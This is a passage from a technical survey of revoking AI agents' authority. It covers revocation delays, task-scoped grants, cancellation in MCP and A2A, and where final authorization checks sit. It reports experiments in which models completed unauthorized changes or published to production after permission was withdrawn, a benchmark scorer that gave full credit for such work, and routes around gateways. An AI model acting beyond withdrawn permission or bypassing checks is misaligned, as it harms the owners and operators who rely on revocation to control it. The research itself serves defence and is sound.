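| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 500 |
| Access to SharePoint or Teams, for most events | 10–40 seconds | 1,000–4,000 |
| Newer type of Gemini key | About 1 minute | 6,000 |
| Access to Exchange | Up to about 5 minutes | Up to 30,000 |
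| Older type of Google key | 8–23 minutes | 48,000–138,000 |

The numbers for the older Google keys are too high because only some of Google's servers still accepted a deleted key. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one of Leon's trials and 5% in another. Google first declined to treat the delay as a security problem, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026.

With these delays, pushed revocation can let through more operations than token expiry. If one tick is a second, the notice in Parakhin's fast scenario took five seconds to arrive, and 500 operations went through before it did. At Exchange's five minutes, 30,000 would have gone through, five times as many as with the 60-second token. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes for urgent events and up to a day for changes to access policies or group membership.

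Rules about network location were an exception. Insinuator found that services enforced them immediately in every measurement. Each service already has a copy of the rule and can compare it with the address of the incoming request without waiting for a notice.

A revocation notice can also arrive without taking effect. Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways and two receivers, each passing notices to four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, so the issuer's records showed successful delivery, but the receiver's gateways kept accepting the revoked permission. In each of 30 trials, 112 of 225 calls took effect, and a second set of 30 gave the same result. About half the calls took effect because half the gateways were blocked, so the proportion does not show how often such faults happen. Liu and colleagues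 recommend treating a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check has found no forbidden effects during a set period.

If a notice never reaches a gateway, *d* has no upper limit, and pushed revocation alone does not limit the number of unauthorized operations. A budget or an expiry time at the gateway would still end the access eventually. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a working agent, built on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, that chose its own calls. When notices arrived, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's calls after the revocation. When notices did not arrive, the agent made 344 more calls over 18 runs, causing 145 changes to files and databases. The agent averaged 19 of these calls per run, and at most six runs can have exceeded 50, so a budget of 50 would have stopped few runs.

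## The case for ending all authority with the task

A budget of 50 operations, like a one-hour expiry time, is a guess about how much access a job will need. If the job finishes early, the agent keeps the remaining access. The alternative is to end authority when the work that justified it ends. *Lingering Authority*, also by Santos-Grueiro, applies this idea to coding agents. The title refers to access that an agent received for one part of a task and can still use after that part is done.

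Coding agents often have access to the same files and commands for a whole task. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network connections, usually keeps the same limits throughout the task too. If an agent needs a file for ten minutes of a three-hour run, such a sandbox lets the agent access it for all three hours.

### One more file

Santos-Grueiro's main example is a small programming job. The agent has to add an optional timeout, a setting that limits how long a program waits, to the file `src/api.py` and pass it on to `src/serialization.py`. (This timeout is part of the software and has nothing to do with the agent's permissions.)

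Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use and which events end temporary access. Portico, a monitor that sits between the agent and its tools, enforces the contract.

| Step | What the agent does | What Portico does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the task | Opens the API file, its test and the command that runs the test |
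| 2 | Tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
| 3 | Asks for the serialization file | Grants access and issues handles for the agent's next turn |
| 4 | Reads and edits the file | Allows both |
| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | Withdraws the handles before the agent's next action |
| 6 | Tries an old handle again | Refuses |

A handle is a reference that stands for one kind of access to one resource. Portico itself stores the details, including the task, the file, the permitted operation and the epoch of the grant. After step 5 the agent may still have the file's name, but it can't open the file with the name alone. To edit the file again it needs a new grant, which requires a new event such as another phase of work or a person's approval.

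Portico closes a grant when a test that Portico itself launched passes, when the workflow software moves to another phase, or when an authenticated person revokes access. If the model merely writes that the subtask is complete, Portico logs the statement but leaves the grant open. Because closing a grant doesn't depend on the agent's word, a hijacked agent can't keep access to a file by refusing to declare its work finished. It could still deliberately keep the tests failing, so the contract in the example also ends access when the phase ends.

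### Results with and without closure

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same turns but never withdrew them. Both versions completed every task over ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a temporary file, Portico refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. In six tests that replayed an old handle to write to a file, Portico blocked every write and the other version carried out every one. The results were the same in six more cases, in which a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was told to reuse an old handle for file writes, changes to a Git repository or network requests.

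The two versions differ only in whether they withdraw grants, so the comparison confirms that Portico works as designed. The comparison does not measure how often agents would misuse leftover access without being told to.

Tight limits also stop some legitimate work. Santos-Grueiro ran 37 coding tasks five times each. An agent with only its starting files succeeded in 21% of runs, compared with 87% under Portico's temporary grants and 97% with a fixed list of permitted files and tools. Portico recorded no forbidden actions in these runs, but the same contract both restricted the agent and defined what counted as forbidden. Santos-Grueiro scored the old-handle writes against separate files that Portico never read.

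On 14 tasks in real Python projects, every method finished all 14 without a forbidden action, even the one that gave the agent full access. Closing access therefore neither reduced completion on these tasks nor prevented any forbidden action that the tests could detect. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of task and model setup, Portico completed 31, while a version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed access too early or gave no trusted way to reopen it, and to models that did not ask again. Passing tests suggest that a subtask is finished but do not prove it, so a contract that relies on them can close access at the wrong time, as an expiry time can.

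Portico also depends on a good contract. When Santos-Grueiro changed the contract to offer the packaging notes on request, Portico granted them and the violation followed. Every tool call also has to pass through the monitor, which must identify the resource and effect involved. Shell commands are difficult to classify this way because one line can read a file, change another and send both over the network. Portico refuses commands it cannot classify or requires explicit approval for them.

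The test software handled one request at a time, so no call was still running when a grant closed. In a system that runs calls in parallel, the tests might pass while a write to the file is still pending. Such a system has to either finish the write before closing the grant or check the handle again immediately before the write takes effect.

### Work that outlives its agent

Work that can continue after an agent stops is harder to handle than a write that takes milliseconds. Suppose the online shop's engineer calls off the release one evening and shuts down the agent. By then the agent has queued the deployment, scheduled an announcement for the morning, asked a second agent to update the help pages and reserved extra servers with a cloud provider. All of this can go ahead without the first agent. Engineers use queues and schedulers partly so that work continues when the program that requested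 it stops.

Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that actions in widely used agent frameworks still took effect after a cancellation or timeout.

Zhu and Wang, in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine the signs that people commonly take as proof that an agent has stopped.

| What the engineer sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process has ended | That one process is no longer running | Queued jobs, scheduled jobs and other agents carry on |
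| The issuer has revoked the agent's token | The issuer no longer honours that token | Tokens derived from it still work, and services finish jobs they have already accepted |
| A service has acknowledged a cancellation | The service received the request | The underlying work continues |

### What a cancellation request promises

Two common agent protocols define cancellation in a way that makes the last row possible. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, handles long-running work in its 28 July version through an extension called Tasks (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When a tool call will take a while, the server returns a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress or cancel.

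Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a valid cancellation request but does not have to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed". The client can delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, and it does not have to check the outcome. Both sides can therefore follow the specification without the client ever learning whether the work stopped.

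Each task can also have a time to live, after which the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. This is not an expiry time for the agent's authority, and the specification does not require the server to stop the work at that point.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a server to try to cancel a task when asked but does not guarantee success, since the task may have already finished or reached a stage where the server can't cancel it. The server returns the task's updated state or an error. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for one A2A cancellation call, the caller should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but a lack of updates is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

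Neither protocol could reasonably guarantee more. A server cannot recall a payment that a bank has already accepted, and a remote agent may have passed the work on to services it does not control. "Cancelled" describes the state of a task record, so it is a mistake to treat it as a statement about authority.

### Raising the epoch and closing each service

Zhu and Wang propose root-scoped authorization quiescence, a way to establish that withdrawn authority can have no further effects. A root is an original grant from which an agent and its helpers draw their permissions, such as the engineer's approval of the release. A root is quiescent when nothing that relies on it can produce a new effect and a record exists of everything that services accepted under it before they closed.

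Suppose the approval has authority epoch 7. Shutting it down takes four steps.

1. **Raise the epoch.** A central ledger changes the epoch from 7 to 8 in one atomic step. Nobody can now obtain, widen or delegate authority under epoch 7. The ledger also fixes the list of services to close and the list of messages that agents have already sent under the old epoch.
2. **Place a barrier at each service.** Each service learns of the change and records a barrier in its own log. After the barrier, it refuses anything that relies on epoch 7.
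3. **Account for earlier work.** Each service reports the jobs it accepted before its barrier and the messages it sent or received.
4. **Report a verdict.** A separate verifier examines the reports and decides whether the root is quiescent.

Step 1 retires every grant under epoch 7 without anyone having to find individual tokens. Epoch 8 gives nobody access until someone issues a new grant. But an agent that already has permission under epoch 7 can still use any service that hasn't yet placed its barrier, because that service will still accept epoch 7.

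For example, the ledger raises the epoch at 21:00:00. The deployment service places its barrier at 21:00:05, and the email service places its own at 21:00:20. A deployment command that arrives at 21:00:12 fails. An email request that arrives at the same time succeeds, and the email service has to issue a receipt showing that it accepted the request before its barrier. An email request at 21:00:25 fails. Each service accepts or rejects a request based on whether it comes before or after the barrier in that service's own log, so the services' clocks do not need to agree.

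Messages in transit need separate treatment. One service may truthfully report that it has nothing to send, then send a job a moment later. The receiving service may truthfully report an empty inbox just before the job arrives. Both reports are correct, and the job is missing from both. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier. Let *T* be the messages on the ledger's list, *S* the messages that services record sending under the old epoch, and *R* the messages that receivers have accepted, refused or let expire. The accounts balance only when

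*S* = *T* = *R*

The sets must contain the same messages, since equal totals can hide a missing receipt. For example, two receipts for message 1 and none for message 2 still total two. A service that accepts a message becomes responsible for the resulting job and must account for that job too.

The verifier can return three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every service has closed and all the accounts balance. "Not quiescent" means the verifier found something live, such as an open job or an unanswered message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The verifier never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent" just because time has passed or a service has not answered repeated requests.

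Past effects remain even in the "quiescent" state. If the email service sent an announcement at 21:00:12, customers have it, and the engineer has to decide whether to send a correction.

### A worker with two sources of authority

Shutting down a root is harder when another root supports some of the same work. In Zhu and Wang's example, a remote worker draws authority from roots A and B. Work under A has left a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels the task and revokes the original token, and the local process ends. Declaring A finished at this point would revoke too little, because the message is still in the queue and the worker can turn the reservation into a purchase or some other lasting effect.

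Shutting down the worker would revoke too much, because B's owner has not withdrawn B. But letting the worker carry on unchanged could allow it to finish A's job and present it as B's. Each job therefore needs its own decision about whether it may continue, rather than one decision for the whole worker.

Zhu and Wang record which combinations of roots could justify each job and which one does. The table shows what happens to a job when someone retires A.

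| What could justify the job | What justifies it now | When A ends |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A | The job must end |
| A or B | B | The job continues |
| A or B | A | The job can continue only after a formal switch to B |
| A and B together | A and B | The job must end |

The switch in the third row requires a new authorization decision under B's current epoch. B's owner may have tightened the rules since the job began, so it isn't enough that B could justify the job in theory. The new decision covers exactly the same remaining operation, so the worker can't use the switch to widen the job. The system changes the job's justification in one atomic step and issues a receipt.

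*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a related system, VERA, which keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent chain of authorization still reaches it. This prevents over-revocation but does not by itself deal with the message that A's work left in the queue, so Zhu and Wang add barriers and message accounts.

### Seventeen executions and 44 altered records

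Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 test cases. In the central comparison, a worker process scheduled an effect before anyone intervened. It then acknowledged a cancellation and attempted the effect anyway.

| Test | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | The service accepted both late effects |
| Epoch raised, no barrier | 1 | The service accepted the late effect |
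| Epoch raised and barrier in place | 2 | The service rejected both late effects |
| The same, after a restart or from a process with an outdated copy of the ledger | 2 | The service rejected both late effects |
| Job switched from root A to root B | 1 | The job continued under B |
| Effects accepted before the barrier | 1 | The service issued receipts for both effects |
| Job or message still open | 2 | Not quiescent |
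| Silent service or missing barrier | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Repeated requests and invalid records | 4 | The system followed its rules in all four |

One late effect disproves the claim that an acknowledged cancellation means the work has stopped. In the comparison, the worker had scheduled its effect before the interventions, and only the barrier led the service to reject it.

The suite cannot measure how common late effects are, because Zhu and Wang programmed the worker to produce them. The effects were harmless entries in a local file, and no outside provider took part. The design uses labels such as "MCP task" for kinds of service, and the tests do not show that any real MCP or A2A server can place a barrier or supply the required receipts.

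Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker with its own list of expected outcomes. It reconstructed the decisions from the recorded events and agreed with all 17 results. They then altered the records in 44 ways, recomputing the hashes each time so that a simple tampering check would find nothing wrong. The checker rejected all 44 alterations, including one that moved the sending of a message to after the epoch change and others that copied plausible details from a different case.

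This is good evidence that the checker examines what the records mean as well as whether their hashes match. But Zhu and Wang chose the alterations, and the checker can assess only what the records contain. If a provider signs a false statement that it has closed, the signature proves only who made the statement.

The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof that assumes the list of services is complete, every barrier works, and each service records every relevant job and message. As with commit-time authorization, the guarantee does not cover a script that bypasses the listed services, so the verifier could report "quiescent" while such a script could still act.

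### Providers that offer no evidence

Some providers offer no way to list pending jobs, place a barrier or confirm a final result. Suppose the shop cancels its server reservation with such a provider and hears nothing back. The provider may have dropped the request, or may still act on the request tomorrow. A verifier cannot distinguish these cases from outside, so if it answers "quiescent" when the request has been dropped, it will also give that answer when the request is still pending, and be wrong. Zhu and Wang conclude that "indeterminate" is the only sound verdict. A better verifier would not change that, because only the provider has the missing information.

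If the provider enforces a deadline by reliably refusing to act on any reservation more than 24 hours old, the shop can treat a reservation as closed a day after making it, plus an allowance for clock error. The shop's authority at that provider then expires at a set time, up to a day after the task ends.

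## Whether the agent, a gateway or the service should make the final check

Some component must apply expiry times, approval checks, operation budgets and task endings to each request, and designs differ over which component should make the final check. In the online shop's release, the agent could reread the engineer's approval before sending the command. A gateway could check the approval as the command passes through, or the deployment service could check it while switching customers to the new version.

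The agent has the best information about the purpose of a task. If a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket for no more than $600, the airline and the gateway may have no record of that limit. The agent can also change its plan when circumstances change. But it may misread what it finds, and an attacker who hijacks the agent also controls the check.

A gateway handles requests to many services, so it can apply rules that no single service could. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to summarize the issues in one engineering project, using a credential that can read many projects. The service that stores the issues would accept a request for any of those projects, because it checks what the credential allows and has no record of the assignment. A gateway that has a record of the assignment can refuse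 requests for the other projects. It can also require approval for deployments after office hours, or limit the total effect of several actions.

The service controls the effect of an action, so it can refuse later than any other component, but it often lacks context. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point, from a guard beside the model to the service that owns the resource, and find that the service often has only the identity of whoever holds the credential. Across this range, they report that checks closer to the resource have more power to block an action but less information about the task, and they recommend using several layers.

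### Agents that could have noticed

Santos-Grueiro tested how well agents make this check themselves by giving five language models 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a local service. The prompt allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, usually after the agent had prepared the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions.

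The test had three versions. In the first, the change was silent. In the second, the software announced it in the result of the preparation step. In the third, the software did not announce it, but the agent could query a status tool at any time. Each task ran with two different changes, so each model had 36 runs per version. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete and the change unauthorized when the service had no protection of its own.

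| Model | Silent | Announced | Available by query | Queried after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

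Fable's totals are smaller because the table counts only the runs it answered. Anthropic's interface refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs across the whole study, classing them as cybersecurity work, a category that also catches harmless requests. The refusals were about as common when nothing had changed as when something had, so they were not a reaction to lost authority. But the interface refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's answered runs are not a random sample, and its figures are hard to compare with those of the other models.

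The silent runs overstate how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36, the owner changed something the agent's ordinary tools could not reveal, such as the approval itself, so any completed task was unauthorized. The other 14 are a fairer test because the agent could have found the change by reading again. Gemma still made an unauthorized change in 13 of them, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in nine and GPT in eight. Fable did so in six of the 11 it answered.

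Announcing the change worked well for the three stronger models. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the final write together with the preparation request, before an announcement could reach it. Santos-Grueiro separately compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change, where the announcement came before any write. Sonnet's unauthorized completions fell from 29 to none over 34 such pairs, and GPT's fell from 17 to none over 20. This is good evidence that the announcement caused the drop.

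The status tool helped only the model that queried it often. GPT queried it after the change in 34 runs and made two unauthorized changes. Sonnet, which responded perfectly to announcements, queried it in only 12 runs and made 22 unauthorized changes. A design that relies on the agent to check is therefore less reliable with some models than others. Even an agent that checks can make an unauthorized change, because the owner can withdraw approval between the check and the action.

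A narrower experiment gave the models a validation result and asked them to commit or abort, with no chance to look again. When the result indicated that the evidence was invalid, Qwen committed in 207 of 215 cases, GPT in four, and Gemma and Sonnet in none. Fable committed in eight of the 128 it answered. But GPT aborted all 54 cases in which nothing was wrong, and Sonnet aborted 32 of them. GPT's low count is therefore weak evidence that it could tell valid authority from invalid.

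### Full marks for unauthorized work

Ordinary tests of agents can miss these failures. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the official score for a run is based on the final state of the shop's database. Santos-Grueiro took three of these tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a revocable permission stored outside the database. In one version, the customer withdrew it immediately before the agent's first change.

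Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorized change in all three of their runs, and the scorer gave all 12 runs full credit. Qwen made it once, also for full credit. Permission was withdrawn too late for the agents to notice, so the result shows a flaw in the scoring. A company that chose an agent by its τ-bench score would not learn whether the agent had permission for its actions. Qwen never queried its status, but whenever another agent did and learned of the withdrawal from the reply, it did not make the change.

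The most realistic of these studies used the coding framework OpenHands. Agents fixed two historical bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then tested the code, committed it to a repository and published it. A release service outside the agent's sandbox held separate permissions for production and staging. Its instructions named a command for checking whether permission was still valid.

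In one condition, the service withdrew permission for production silently, after the agent had read it, and then checked only that the repository was in the expected state. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production without permission in all 12 of their runs. Their code passed the tests every time. In another, the service also checked the permission as part of the publishing step, and none of the 12 attempts reached production. No agent in those 12 protected runs used the status command before trying to publish. (Most then published to staging, as the instructions directed.)

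Qwen and Gemma published in only two of their 32 runs, and most of the rest ended in errors, so they add little evidence. The protected service's result of zero was again certain in advance. The more useful finding is that capable models read a permission once, wrote correct code and published it without checking the permission again.

### Remembering a revocation

An agent might need fewer status checks if it kept a good record of every permission others had granted or withdrawn. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this record must contain more than a list of who has access now.

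Suppose a company lets a coordinating agent export customer data, and the coordinator passes the permission to a reporting agent. If the company later revokes the coordinator's permission, the reporting agent loses access too, unless the company had also given it permission directly. Until then, the reporting agent can export data in either case. Choi and colleagues prove that with *N* agents and one permission, at least *N*(*N* − 1)/2 yes-or-no facts (45 for ten agents) can affect later decisions without affecting anyone's current access.

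They tested whether two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, could keep such a record. Each model received events in eight batches and rewrote its notes after each batch, without access to the earlier events. The notes could be up to 1,024 tokens long. The model then received one more revocation and had to classify an action as allowed or not allowed. Cases came in pairs with opposite answers, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both right.

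| Information the model worked from | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 pairs | 61 of 96 pairs |
| The full history of events | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| An exact record of the grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact record would have fitted within the limit in every case, so lack of space does not explain the difference. Some notes kept a delegated permission but dropped the one it came from. In other cases the notes were adequate but the model still answered wrongly. On the tests involving expiry, Gemma's notes passed a set of checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but its answers were right in only 15 of those 30. The prompts warned the models that their notes might be incomplete and described the exact record as complete, which may have affected the answers. Choi and colleagues did not run the notes test on GPT-5.6, and stronger models may do better.

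Memory for ordinary facts seems to have a similar weakness. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later information made an earlier memory out of date. The best model scored 55.2%, and models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained one. The scenarios covered everyday topics rather than permissions.

When Choi and colleagues supplied the current decision for the exact request from a trusted source outside the model, four models each got 15 or 16 of 16 pairs right, compared with zero to two when they had only a short extract of events. This shows that the models can use a correct decision, though the test did not require them to work one out. In a separate pair of tests, an authorization check that could block stopped Qwen's unauthorized actions but did not reduce its attempts. Qwen made eight unauthorized attempts in 128 runs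 when the check was advisory, and all eight took effect. It made another eight in 128 runs when the check could block, and none took effect.

### Checking just before the action

Another approach leaves the decision with the agent but has the surrounding software check the facts again, as close to the action as possible. Lilienthal and Hong tried this with GPT-4o in an August 2025 study. They built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from existing agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 could contain a gap. For example, an agent might read a calendar and then book a meeting, assuming the calendar hadn't changed.

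Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. The requests were explicit about what to do, which left little room to plan differently. Lilienthal and Hong also tried to detect risky pairs of calls automatically from the tool descriptions. Their method found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in GPT-4o's plans.

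Fusing two tools into one had a much larger effect. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average interval between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to process the first result before requesting the second call. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tool as atomic, but 0.07 seconds is long enough for another program to change a record. A newer model than GPT-4o might plan better, but the benefit of fusing doesn't depend on planning, because the model no longer acts between the two calls.

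Web pages create the same problem on a larger scale, because they change while the agent is deciding where to click. In March 2026, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine specially built cases, to which they added tests on five real sites: Amazon, eBay, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. The cases fall into three groups:

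- **The layout changes.** A subscription box appears over the link the agent meant to click.
- **A value changes.** The agent may buy a ticket for up to $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 before it clicks.
- **Something expires.** A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 tests. The other three resisted the layout changes because they select a named part of the page, such as a particular button, instead of a position on the screen. That doesn't help when the price has changed, and all ten agents failed every test involving changed values or expiry. Some of these failures are minor, such as reporting a share price that is a few seconds old, and most involve changed facts rather than withdrawn permission. But the user gave permission to buy a ticket only at $600 or less, so buying one at $700 exceeds that permission.

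Jiang and colleagues added a check to one of the agents, a sample program from OpenAI. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's structure, its text and the size of its elements. Just before the click, the software checks this record. If the record is empty, the click goes ahead; otherwise the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

They ran each of the 14 tests ten times and counted a test as failed if any run went wrong. The unmodified agent failed all 14, and so did an agent whose prompt warned it to be careful about page updates. The agent with the check failed none. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model takes several seconds to choose an action. These scores count only wrong actions, so an agent that stopped every time would also have a perfect score.

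A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues estimate how easily an attacker could use it. Suppose planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the gap lasts *w* seconds. An attacker who changes the page at the best possible moment succeeds with a probability of

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13 ÷ 5, or 2.6%. In real trials, the attack worked twice in 1,000 attempts when the change came at a fixed time and three times in 1,000 when the timing was random. The risk on each click is therefore small, but a malicious page that many agents visit would sometimes succeed.

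Closing the gap would require browser support. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent submit a click together with a condition, such as the exact button it expects, so that the browser acts only if the condition still holds. That would make the check and the click atomic on the page, but it would not catch a price change on the airline's server that had not yet reached the screen.

How well a final check works depends on what it can observe. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between a desktop agent's screenshot and its click over ten tasks. A check of the screen and the open windows just before the click caught every window-level change in 180 trials, but almost none of the web page changes that left the screen looking the same.

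### Gateways and the routes around them

Millstone and colleagues tested a gateway in front of simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. In their main comparison, failures fell from 57.6% of trials without the gateway to 0.2% with it. Agents fulfilled fewer requests with the gateway (60.9%, down from 79.1%), but the share of tasks they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

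The study is stronger evidence for gateways in general than for using them to enforce time-based rules. Millstone and colleagues did not evaluate time-based rules, cumulative limits, human approval, or controls on writing to live systems. They also work for Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version of the gateway in production.

Their guarantees depend on every request to a service going through the gateway. An agent with a second credential for the deployment service can bypass it. The platform must also attach the agent's identity to each request, because an agent that could choose its own identity could choose one with more permissive rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a similar single checkpoint, which narrows the permission each time one agent delegates to another. In its design, the gateway supplements each service's own authorization.

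The time between a gateway's check and the resulting change depends heavily on whether the gateway sits before or after any queue. The shop's gateway checked the request before the agent queued the job, almost eight hours before the change took effect. A gateway between the worker program and the deployment service would reduce that gap to three minutes. It could not close the gap completely, because the change happens inside the service after the gateway has let the command through.

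### Checks inside the write

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a change falls in that last interval. The tests covered 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, on the PostgreSQL database. A second program changed the records at the worst moment for each kind of protection. In five of the 11 test conditions, that change made the agent's action unsafe.

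When the agent's software read the record, checked it and then sent an ordinary write, unsafe writes got through in 45.5% of trials. This was the same rate as with no check, because the check failed every time the action had become unsafe. No unsafe writes got through when the database tested the condition as part of the write. Both methods could check the same facts, but only the database's test ensured that they were still true when the write happened.

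An atomic check at the service can still fail if it relies on the agent to report what it read. A common method lets a write proceed only if the record still has the version number that the agent read. Zheng and colleagues tested this using the number the model wrote in its request, and 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models copied the number wrongly. If an agent reads version 17 but writes 18, and someone then updates the record to version 18, the numbers match and the database accepts a write based on outdated facts. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. When the surrounding software recorded the version at the time of reading, no unsafe writes got through.

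The service can also check only what its policy covers. Zheng and colleagues tried five more hazards that the database's conditions did not cover, and the condition-based check missed all five. Some depended on records outside the row being changed. A single write can test its own row with little overhead, but checking facts stored elsewhere requires coordination with whatever program changes them, for example through the single-use reservations that link an approval service to a deployment service.

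### What each location can guarantee

The evidence gives the three locations different jobs.

| Final check made by | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Nothing, since the model may err or an attacker may control it | No condition is enough |
| A gateway | A request that breaks the gateway's rules at the time of the check goes no further | Every request passes through the gateway, and its records are current |
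| The service | The service's own records authorize the effect as it happens | The service checks and acts in one atomic step, using facts from trusted sources |

The agent's check is still useful. In Santos-Grueiro's study, announcements stopped almost all unauthorized changes by the stronger models, which leaves fewer for the gateway and the service to refuse. The agent is also often the only component with the user's full instructions. If those instructions contain a firm limit, it is safest to copy it into something the service can enforce. An airline that accepted orders with a maximum price could refuse the $700 ticket itself, even if the agent's view of the page was out of date.

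For the shop's release, the deployment service should make the last check, because it can read the approval and switch the servers under one lock. The gateway should check the rules that the deployment service has no records for, such as the rule that the release must belong to this agent's task. If those rules can change at short notice, the service also needs either the rules themselves or a short-lived reservation based on them.

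When an outside mail provider sends the shop's announcements without checking the shop's approval records, the last check the shop controls is at its own gateway. The shop can place this gateway after all of its queues and hold each message there until it is due.

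## What repeated checks cost in delay, interrupted work and human attention

Every check takes time and can cause legitimate work to fail, and some checks also interrupt a person. More frequent checks catch a withdrawn approval sooner, but past some point they do more harm than the outdated approvals would. Current proposals therefore differ on how often a system should recheck an agent's authority, and they also differ on which component should do it.

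### Delay from automatic checks

Santos-Grueiro timed CommitGate, which looks for a complete justification before a service makes a change, against a simpler program that made the same checks on the same evidence. CommitGate typically took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request. On average, it added less than one millisecond to the whole path, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds and included obtaining a reservation and writing the change.

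These figures compare two ways of making the same checks, so they do not measure how much time a service would save by making none. But if the model takes five seconds to choose an action, the whole path adds only about 1% to that time. All the cloud machines were in one zone, and a distant approval service would add more delay.

Delay matters more when a permission lasts only a fraction of a second. In one test, sixteen workers shared a single client program, and the typical gap between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. Almost no 100-millisecond reservation led to a completed change. When each worker had its own program, the gap fell to about 21 milliseconds and over 95% of changes went through. Lengthening the reservations to 300 milliseconds raised the share to at least 99.69%. An organisation should therefore measure its own delays before it sets very short permissions.

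A system can also do the slow part of a check earlier, as ZeroGate does by reviewing known actions in advance. Wang tested ZeroGate with 4,800 uploads to cloud storage, half with approval on demand and half with approval in advance. In the table, the final step runs from when a worker picks up an upload until the worker receives permission to send it. The total runs from the start of the review until the storage service confirms the file.

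| Uploads handled at once | Final step, on demand | Final step, in advance | Mean total, on demand | Mean total, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

The figures for the final step are 95th percentiles, so 95% of uploads took no longer than that. The totals are much longer with early approval because the test software approved all 160 uploads in a batch before sending any. This would not delay a report that has to wait for its publication time anyway. An upload that could go at once is held up, and its approval has more time to become outdated.

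### The price of a smaller operation budget

An operation budget spreads the cost of one check over several operations. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* gives the overhead of a budget of *n* operations as

overhead = *Δ* / *n*

where *Δ* is the time a recheck takes, in the simulator's ticks. With *Δ* = 1, a budget of 50 has an overhead of 1/50, or 2%, and a budget of 10 has an overhead of 10%. The smaller budget cuts the most an agent can do after a revocation from 50 operations to 10, at the price of five times as many checks.

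The 2% is the share of operations that trigger a recheck. It equals the extra time only if each operation also takes one tick. In the paper's fastest scenario, the agent makes 100 operations a tick, so it uses up a budget of 50 in half a tick. If it then waited a whole tick for each recheck, the job would take three times as long. For a recheck that takes *r* milliseconds and operations that take *o* milliseconds each, the extra time is

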